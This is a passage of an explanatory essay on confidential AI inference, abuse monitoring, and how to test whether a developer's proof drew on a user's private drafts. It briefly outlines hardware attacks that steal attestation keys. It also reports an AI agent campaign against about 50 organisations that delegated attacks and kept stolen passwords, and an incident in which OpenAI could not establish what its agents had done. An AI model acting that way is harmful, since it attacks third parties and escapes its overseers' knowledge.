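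Google's *Private AI Compute* runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. According to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*, its first uses were suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones, and an outside auditor examined the initial design. The ordinary processors use an AMD trusted execution environment (TEE), but Google claims only that the AI chips have properties "comparable to a typical TEE". *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, criticises Google's system for being closed-source, with no binary for outsiders to inspect. Because Google also makes the AI chips, writes the software and runs the data centre, users have to rely on Google and its auditor for most of the assurance. A draft pasted into the ordinary Gemini app still falls under that app's storage rules.

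Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages, and since 2026 it has also supported Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to Meta's AI. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that the system combines AMD processors with NVIDIA graphics processors. Meta has published a technical paper and let two security firms review the system. One of the firms, NCC Group, examined the logging and the public records of software and prompts, among other things, in its *WhatsApp Message Summarization Report* (2025).

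Businesses can also rent protected machines from cloud companies and run a model there. If the model is also secret, its owner needs protection from the host. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) sets out a design in which the owner releases the key to the encrypted model only after the server passes attestation. The software then decrypts the model inside the protected memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service in which Intel independently checks the attestation reports.

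| System | Use | Models | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Siri and other Apple Intelligence features | Apple's, some built with Gemini technology | Log, binaries, some source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | Some Pixel features | Gemini | Technical brief and audit, but no binaries, according to *OpenPcc* |
| Meta Private Processing | WhatsApp summaries and Incognito Chat | Meta's | Log, technical paper, outside reviews |
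| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Business customers | Cohere's | Attestation reports |
| Anthropic | Published design only | None known | The design paper |
| OpenAI | In development | None known | No code |

### Plans at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its design in June 2025 as *Confidential Inference Systems*, written with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Irregular says the design aims to protect model weights as well as users' data. These aims fit together commercially, since safeguards that keep staff from reading the mathematician's draft can also keep thieves from stealing a model worth billions. *OpenPcc* describes the paper as a high-level design rather than a deployable system.

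OpenAI has considered encrypting temporary chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* now describes a team that uses trusted execution environments to keep data private "even from OpenAI", in ChatGPT, the API and future devices. The advertisement is good evidence that OpenAI is working on this, but not that it will launch anything soon. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives about a 70% chance that both companies will launch such systems by mid-2027.

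### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The first two work against servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail also works against the current type, and so against the latest Intel and AMD protections. The attacker puts a small device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's core, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

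The most serious result is the theft of attestation keys, which sign the hardware reports. With a stolen key, an attacker could make an unprotected server look protected, and the mathematician's device would then encrypt lemma 4 to a key that the attacker holds. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported that the researchers showed stolen keys could defeat NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors in the same way.

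Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks, according to SecurityWeek. That answer may satisfy a bank worried about remote hackers, but it is much less helpful in a dispute with an AI developer that runs its own data centre, because the suspected party has physical access to the hardware.

Apple does plan for attackers with physical access to the machines. It photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution, seals the servers with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks. For the machines in Google's data centres, it keeps a permanent public record of the hardware. The most sensitive components also require signatures rooted in chips from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker should need more than a key stolen from some other Intel server. Running the service in another company's data centre also helps,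 because a dishonest developer would need the host's cooperation to touch the machines.

Software faults can be just as damaging, and exploiting them doesn't require physical access to the data centre. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that auditors found before Meta launched its system, including eight high-severity ones, which could have let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* reports that Meta fixed most of them before launch. A typical mistake in such systems is to let the server load a settings file after the processor has taken its measurement. The file can then change what the program does without changing the report.

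Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal bug in Apple's system, the same general kind of flaw that Madhavapeddy fixed in his web library. The finder received a $150,000 bounty. Bounties like this are a good sign because they give skilled outsiders a reason to look for flaws and report them.

### Abuse monitoring, memory and web tools

A sealed system can run a misuse filter on each prompt without anyone seeing the prompt. But if it deletes everything, it cannot detect attacks spread over many requests, which Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is meant to catch. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic has documented one such operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

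Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the replacement that Anthropic was preparing in September, entered public beta in November 2026. The customer encrypts the conversations in its cloud account with its own keys, and an automated system searches them for suspicious patterns. If the system finds one, it writes the customer's security team a report that contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations, and that Anthropic does not train on them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and all the data stays in its environment.

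OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August and planned to begin offering it in September. OpenAI says it would receive only the category and severity of a suspected problem, and the customer could decide whether to share more. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them. If there were 16 categories and four levels of severity, one alert could carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Six bits could identify one of 50 approaches to a theorem if somebody designed the categories for that purpose, but categories for hacking and weapons offences don't distinguish between mathematical approaches.

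Both schemes are for business customers. OpenAI's excludes consumer ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so a mathematician with a Plus subscription would gain nothing from it. Both schemes mainly protect the stored copy of a prompt. The developer's or cloud company's servers still have to decrypt the prompt to answer it, and neither OpenAI's preview nor Pogorelec's account mentions an attestation report that would let customers check the software. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that attestation and encryption could support safety monitoring rather than hinder it. In such a system, the customer's device could confirm that the program reading its conversations was allowed to send out only an alert.

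Memory features create a similar conflict. If the mathematician mentions in April that she works on fluid equations, ChatGPT can use that fact in May only if it has been stored. Axios noted in 2025 that long-term memory requires OpenAI to retain access to user data. A sealed service could store the memory encrypted under a key on her phone and get the key from the phone with each request. If she lost the key, she would lose the memory, and the company couldn't restore it.

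Web search is worse, because the query has to leave the protected system. An agent that searches for "decaying weight blow-up smooth force Euler" gives the search company the main idea of the draft. For mathematics, a fairly good solution is to put the tools inside the protected system. A proof checker such as Lean needs no internet connection, and OpenAI's agents worked from a stored copy of the internet during the Navier–Stokes project. A protected service could offer its users the same thing.

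### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the processor. The server calculates with encrypted numbers and never decrypts them. A toy version keeps only the last two digits of each number. The user's device hides 12 by adding a secret 57, which gives 69, and hides 30 by adding a secret 81, which gives 111, kept as 11. The server adds 69 and 11 and returns 80. The two secrets add up to 138, kept as 38, so the device subtracts 38 from 80 and gets 42, which is 12 + 30. The server has done the addition without learning 12, 30 or 42.

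A language model also needs multiplication, and real schemes allow it. But their ciphertexts contain a little random noise that grows with each operation, so the software must repeatedly reduce it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. The software also has to approximate functions such as the exponential with polynomials, because it can only add and multiply.

This makes the method far too slow for the mathematician. THOR, a research system from 2024, took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a small model of 110 million parameters. If the time grew only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the text, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 13 months on that processor to read her 8,000-token draft, before it began to answer. Newer methods are faster, and a developer could use thousands of processors. But protected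 hardware already runs models at close to normal speed, so companies have had little reason to wait for these methods to improve.

Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a particular model produced an answer, but they would not hide the prompt from the developer that makes the proof. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that they also slow the model by several orders of magnitude.

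### Running a model at home

The mathematician doesn't need an attestation report if she runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on her own computer. She can disconnect the computer from the internet, ask about lemma 4, and delete the transcript before reconnecting. If she stays online, she should check that neither the program that runs the model nor any connected tool sends her text elsewhere.

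Memory limits what she can run. At four bits per parameter, a model with 24 billion parameters takes up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a large server. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and those that fit on a laptop are further behind. That may hardly matter for checking algebra or tidying a proof, but it may decide whether research at the edge of what models can do succeeds. Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress for most of a year even with the leading commercial models.

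Renting a protected server is a reasonable compromise. Phala's *Private Inference* lists open-weight models that run in trusted execution environments, including the large Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens. Processing the draft once would cost 1.6 cents. She would again depend on the hardware, but the company that trained the model would not receive her prompt.

She could also divide the work, keeping the main idea on her laptop and sending a commercial model only routine questions. This takes some discipline, because a string of routine questions about weighted energy estimates may reveal the main idea.

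### What each design shows about training

A system can train on text that nobody can read. Lugani and Narjala (2026) describe Google Cloud machines that can fine-tune models inside trusted execution environments as well as run them. A developer could use such machines to calculate parameter updates from lemma 4, delete the lemma, and export only the updates. Its next model would then have trained on the draft even though its staff had never seen it. So the mathematician needs to know what the sealed program is allowed to send out as well as who can look inside.

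| Design | What the user can check | What this shows about training use |
|---|---|---|
| Attested service with published software | The measurement, the log and the program | The program has no way to train on her prompt or pass it on, unless reviewers missed a fault or somebody broke the hardware |
| Attested service with unpublished software | The measurement and the log | She gets an approved program, but what it does with prompts depends on the operator's word or its auditor's |
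| Storage under the customer's control | The storage logs and keys | The stored copy is protected, but the promise not to train on prompts as they arrive is still a contract |
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption on her own device | The developer never had readable text to train on |
| Model on her own computer | Her network traffic | The developer received nothing |

An attested service could also give her evidence. If her device saved each attestation report with its date, she could later show which program received lemma 4 on 2 June, and specialists could examine that program even if the developer had since replaced it. In a dispute like Buckmaster's, the developer could point to the same program instead of asking people to trust its statement about what its staff had done. The reports would cover only sessions on the protected service, not a draft pasted into an ordinary chatbot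 in March.

The protection ends when her device decrypts the answer, which may well contain a cleaner version of lemma 4 than the one she sent. Her laptop might back the answer up to a cloud service, or an app might attach it to a fault report. As with any other draft, it could also get out if she clicks thumbs-down or a co-author puts it into an ordinary chatbot account.

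## Judging whether a disputed result was reached independently

Buckmaster and Alpöge used an ordinary coding agent, so they have no attestation reports showing which software received their drafts. When a developer publishes a result close to a draft like theirs, an investigator has to rely on the developer's records, experiments on its models, and the two arguments.

A result can be independent in two senses. The developer may have had no information from the draft, or it may have trained on the draft but been able to find the result without it. If the developer promised not to train on the draft, only the first sense would show that it kept that promise. The second matters more for credit, because a draft that made no difference did not contribute to the result.

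### Prompts, agent logs and cut-off dates

An investigator would probably read the prompts first, to check whether anyone had added a hint that appears in no published paper.

The agents' messages could show where each important idea first came up. If agents found an idea after many failed attempts, they probably worked it out for themselves. If the idea was complete in an agent's first message, the model had probably learned it somewhere, perhaps from a published paper. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a model may try several methods before it comes to one it learned in training.

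The logs should also list every search the agents made. According to The Next Web, Mark Chen told journalists that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. The search records could support the part of his statement about AI systems.

The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion tokens, or nearly 100 billion words. One person reading 300 words a minute would need about 2,700 working years to read them, so AI tools would have to do most of the reading. Somebody would still have to establish that the logs were complete, which can be difficult even for the developer. Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026) reported that, two months after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done.

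To find out what the model could have learned before the first prompt, the investigator needs each checkpoint's data cut-off. This is the date of the newest user conversation that contributed to the checkpoint, directly or through synthetic text. If the cut-off was 31 July, the checkpoint could not have learned the Euler breakthrough of 15 August from the pair's sessions. It could still have learned from their earlier drafts, which covered preliminary results and a simpler equation for flow through porous material. OpenAI used at least two checkpoints, so it would have to give a date for each.

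### Searching the training data

If the cut-off date doesn't settle the question, the next step is to search the training files for the mathematicians' sessions. The mathematicians' own sentences and unusual formulas would be better search terms than phrases Codex wrote, because Codex may have written the same phrases for other users.

An investigator can also start from the developer's published proof and search for its wording in the training data, so the mathematicians would not have to hand over their drafts again. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI built OLMoTrace, which does this for the institute's open models. The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds because the institute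 indexed them in advance.

The OLMoTrace team warns that a match between an answer and a training document does not show that the document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same words without it, and many documents may contain the same phrase. For a disputed theorem, such a tool would be best used to list documents for specialists to read. If a user's private session appeared on that list, its presence would need an explanation. An empty list would mostly rule out copying of the text.

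### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training example affected a model's behaviour, and it does not need matching words. Let f(θ) be the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability that the model gives to the key step of a proof. The influence of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Training on z moves the parameters in the direction −∇L(z, θ). The Hessian matrix H measures the curvature of the average training error with respect to the parameters, and therefore how much the other training data limit that movement. The gradient ∇f(θ) measures how much each movement would change the probability of the key step.

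Suppose a model has two parameters and z pushes them by 2 and 1. If the curvatures are 4 and 1, the parameters move by 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/1 = 1. If the slopes of f are 1 and 3, the influence is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3.5. In a training set of a million examples, adding one copy of z would raise the log-probability by about 3.5 millionths.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it by treating the layers separately and ignoring most interactions between parameters, then looked for the training sequences that had most affected particular answers. For smaller models, these sequences often just shared words with the answer, but for the largest they were more often related to it in meaning, sometimes in another language. The method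 could therefore, in principle, connect a proof to a reworded version of lemma 4. But a sequence's influence nearly disappeared when its key phrases were in the opposite order, so even large models did not always generalise as a person would expect.

These scores are estimates because the Hessian is approximate and the formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is rarely true of a large model. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that for neural networks the scores often differ from the results of retraining without the example. The scores more closely match the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model to fit the example less well while keeping its other behaviour much the same. Grosse and colleagues studied pre-trained models, so their results do not cover reinforcement learning.

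In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers back to passages in 160 billion tokens of training text. Their influence method was better than keyword search at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce a given fact, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact. The document that most influenced a model's proof might therefore not contain the proof's main idea.

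*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts the effect of removing data much more accurately by working back through every update of a training run. But the experiments covered only image classifiers and the fine-tuning of fairly small language models, and the method works only if the developer can repeat the run exactly.

OpenAI could calculate the influence of any sessions it found and compare it with that of the published papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If the papers ranked far higher, that would support OpenAI's account. If the sessions ranked higher, that would justify a more expensive test, but it would not be enough to conclude that OpenAI's proof came from the sessions.

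### Retraining and replaying

The direct test is to retrain the model without the disputed sessions and give it the same problem. Suppose the original training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. One new run would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $56 million. Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, so a careful comparison needs several runs with the sessions and several without.

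The models then have to attempt the problem. At the public GPT-6 Astra price that Willison used, the tokens for one replay of the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million. Suppose the original model succeeded in all five of its replays and the retrained model failed in all five. If the two were equally capable, the probability of this result would be at most 1/252, or about 0.4%. The ten replays would cost about $65 million and would still compare only two models, whose difference might come from luck in training.

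If user conversations entered only in a late stage that used 2% of the computing, repeating that stage would cost about $1.1 million in the example. The developer could also skip the full replay and give each model a smaller task, such as completing the crucial lemma from the steps before it. This would be much cheaper, but a model that can complete the lemma might never have attempted it without being asked.

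An even cheaper test is to replay the problem on an existing checkpoint that predates the draft. Success would be strong evidence that the developer did not need the draft, but failure would mean little, because an older checkpoint is usually weaker in many other ways. OpenAI could try this with the version of Astra behind its results of 1 August. That version predates the pair's Euler breakthrough, though not their earlier drafts. OpenAI would have to use the original prompts and, because both sides' papers are now public, a copy of the internet from before 7 September. The agents would also have to find the Euler proof again themselves, because a newer model produced it.

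### Comparing the two arguments

Specialists can compare arguments without access to a model. They did this with OpenAI's August results, and Scientific American reports that within days they had found that two of the most exciting proofs contained ideas from recent papers without proper citation. This was possible because those papers were public. For an unpublished draft, both sides would have to choose experts they trusted to keep it confidential.

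The experts should concentrate on arbitrary choices. Suppose both proofs need an exponent between 1 and 2. If both use 3/2, the match is almost no evidence against independence, because most people would pick 3/2. A match at 17/12 would be much more surprising if neither proof needed that value and no published paper used it. A shared mistake is even better evidence, since two correct proofs may agree only because the mathematics leaves little choice.

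The Navier–Stokes comparison is also complicated because language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, helped write Buckmaster and Alpöge's proofs. OpenAI's newer model may tend to make similar choices, so its proofs and theirs might share an odd exponent or notation even if neither side had any information from the other's work. The experts could check this by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to prove similar lemmas and seeing how often it makes the same choices.

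A clear difference between the proofs is some evidence of independence, but a model could learn one trick from a draft and use it in an otherwise very different proof.

### The evidence in the Navier–Stokes case

| Evidence | What it could exclude | Who holds it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and agent logs | Hints from staff, and searches of user data by the agents | OpenAI | No full set, though OpenAI described its prompts and offered to show them to the pair |
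| Access logs for the pair's sessions | Other direct access, except to de-identified copies | OpenAI | No |
| Staff messages about starting the project | Indirect signals other than the rumour | OpenAI | No |
| Data cut-off of each checkpoint | Training on anything the pair entered after that date | OpenAI | No, only the date training began |
| Search of the training data | Training on the drafts, and on text made from them if OpenAI recorded its origin | OpenAI has the files, the pair have the drafts | No |
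| Influence estimates | No route conclusively | Only OpenAI could calculate them | No |
| Retraining without the sessions | A large effect from training on them | Only OpenAI could do it | No |
| Replay on an earlier checkpoint | Any need for later training data, if the replay succeeds | OpenAI | No |
| Expert comparison | No route conclusively, though it could make close copying unlikely | OpenAI's proof is public, the pair have the dated drafts | Only general statements from each side |

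The best first step would be for OpenAI to publish the cut-off dates. This would be easy, would reveal almost nothing about its methods, and might remove the need to search the most important weeks. An outside auditor would still have to confirm the dates from the training files.

### The advisory group and the October release

In September, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

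Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that nobody outside the group joins its conversations, and that members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He acknowledges that AI companies may ignore the advice or use it for publicity. One reader replied that OpenAI could easily have hired mathematicians if it had wanted to meet academic standards. That may be true, but employees would have found it harder to criticise the company publicly.

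On 29 September, after more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, AGMAI published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. For results that nobody yet understands, it asks them to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how AI came to be used on each problem, which would require a company to mention a rumour like the one OpenAI heard. Finally, it asks them to cite earlier papers that contain related ideas, even if the model found those ideas independently.

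Meeting that last request would settle many arguments over credit without anyone having to establish what a model had learned. It would not help with private drafts, because a developer cannot cite drafts it has never seen. The group's five norms for an initial release do not include a data cut-off date or a search for users' material.

A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's recommendations, and it followed some of them. It published the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, and the average amount of computing used, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that every earlier version of a paper will stay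 public.

OpenAI followed other recommendations only in part. AGMAI had asked for a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI put the papers in its own GitHub repository and said it was still exploring alternatives. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. They also found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. OpenAI did not agree to stop testing problems on private models, arguing that such tests help it develop tools for scientists. Its post does not mention user data.

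The release bears on the Navier–Stokes dispute because it shows how capable the model is. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Constantin. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones, a small share of the total. A model that can do this across most areas of mathematics could plausibly find a proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up from the published papers. That weakens Buckmaster's argument that a model would not arrive at the forced approach within days. But the model's capability does not show that it reached the result independently, because a very capable model can also learn from a draft.

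### What researchers can do beforehand

A researcher can prove that she had an idea by a certain date without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he explained that they spelled "ut tensio, sic vis", his law that a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it. Today a researcher can publish a hash of her draft. A timestamping service can sign the hash with a date or record it in a public blockchain, so nobody has to trust the researcher's clock.

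A researcher should add a long random string r to her draft file and publish the hash H(draft ∘ r). Without r, a rival who guessed the exact wording of a short lemma could hash the guess and check whether it matched. She must keep both r and the exact file.

Timestamps can mislead if people can choose which ones to reveal. Someone could timestamp hashes of "the conjecture is true" and "the conjecture is false" on the same day and later reveal only the correct statement. Hashing a complete proof avoids this problem. A Lean file works especially well because anyone can later check that the proof was finished on that date.

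A preprint also proves priority and lets others cite the work, but it makes the method available to every rival and, before long, to most new models. This makes it much harder to show that a model learned the method from a private session. A researcher who isn't ready to publish can timestamp each substantial draft and post the preprint later.

She can also make a later investigation easier by keeping a sensitive project in a separate account, preferably on business terms, and asking her co-authors to do the same, so that an investigator has only a few accounts to examine. She should export each session, save dated records of her training setting, and timestamp those files too. Such records would immediately settle which type of account Buckmaster used for Codex.

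A hash can show that the mathematician had lemma 4 on 2 June, and her session records are good evidence that the developer received it that day, but neither shows that anyone opened it or trained a model on it. The hash would still help when comparing the two arguments, because the developer could not claim that she had read its proof and then edited her draft.

OpenAI recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on their Euler theorem, so they did not need a hash for it. But dated drafts could matter for their unfinished work on Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI published first. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them, and put less weight on being first. If hiring committees followed that advice, a timestamped draft could earn its author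 credit even if nobody established how the developer found its proof.
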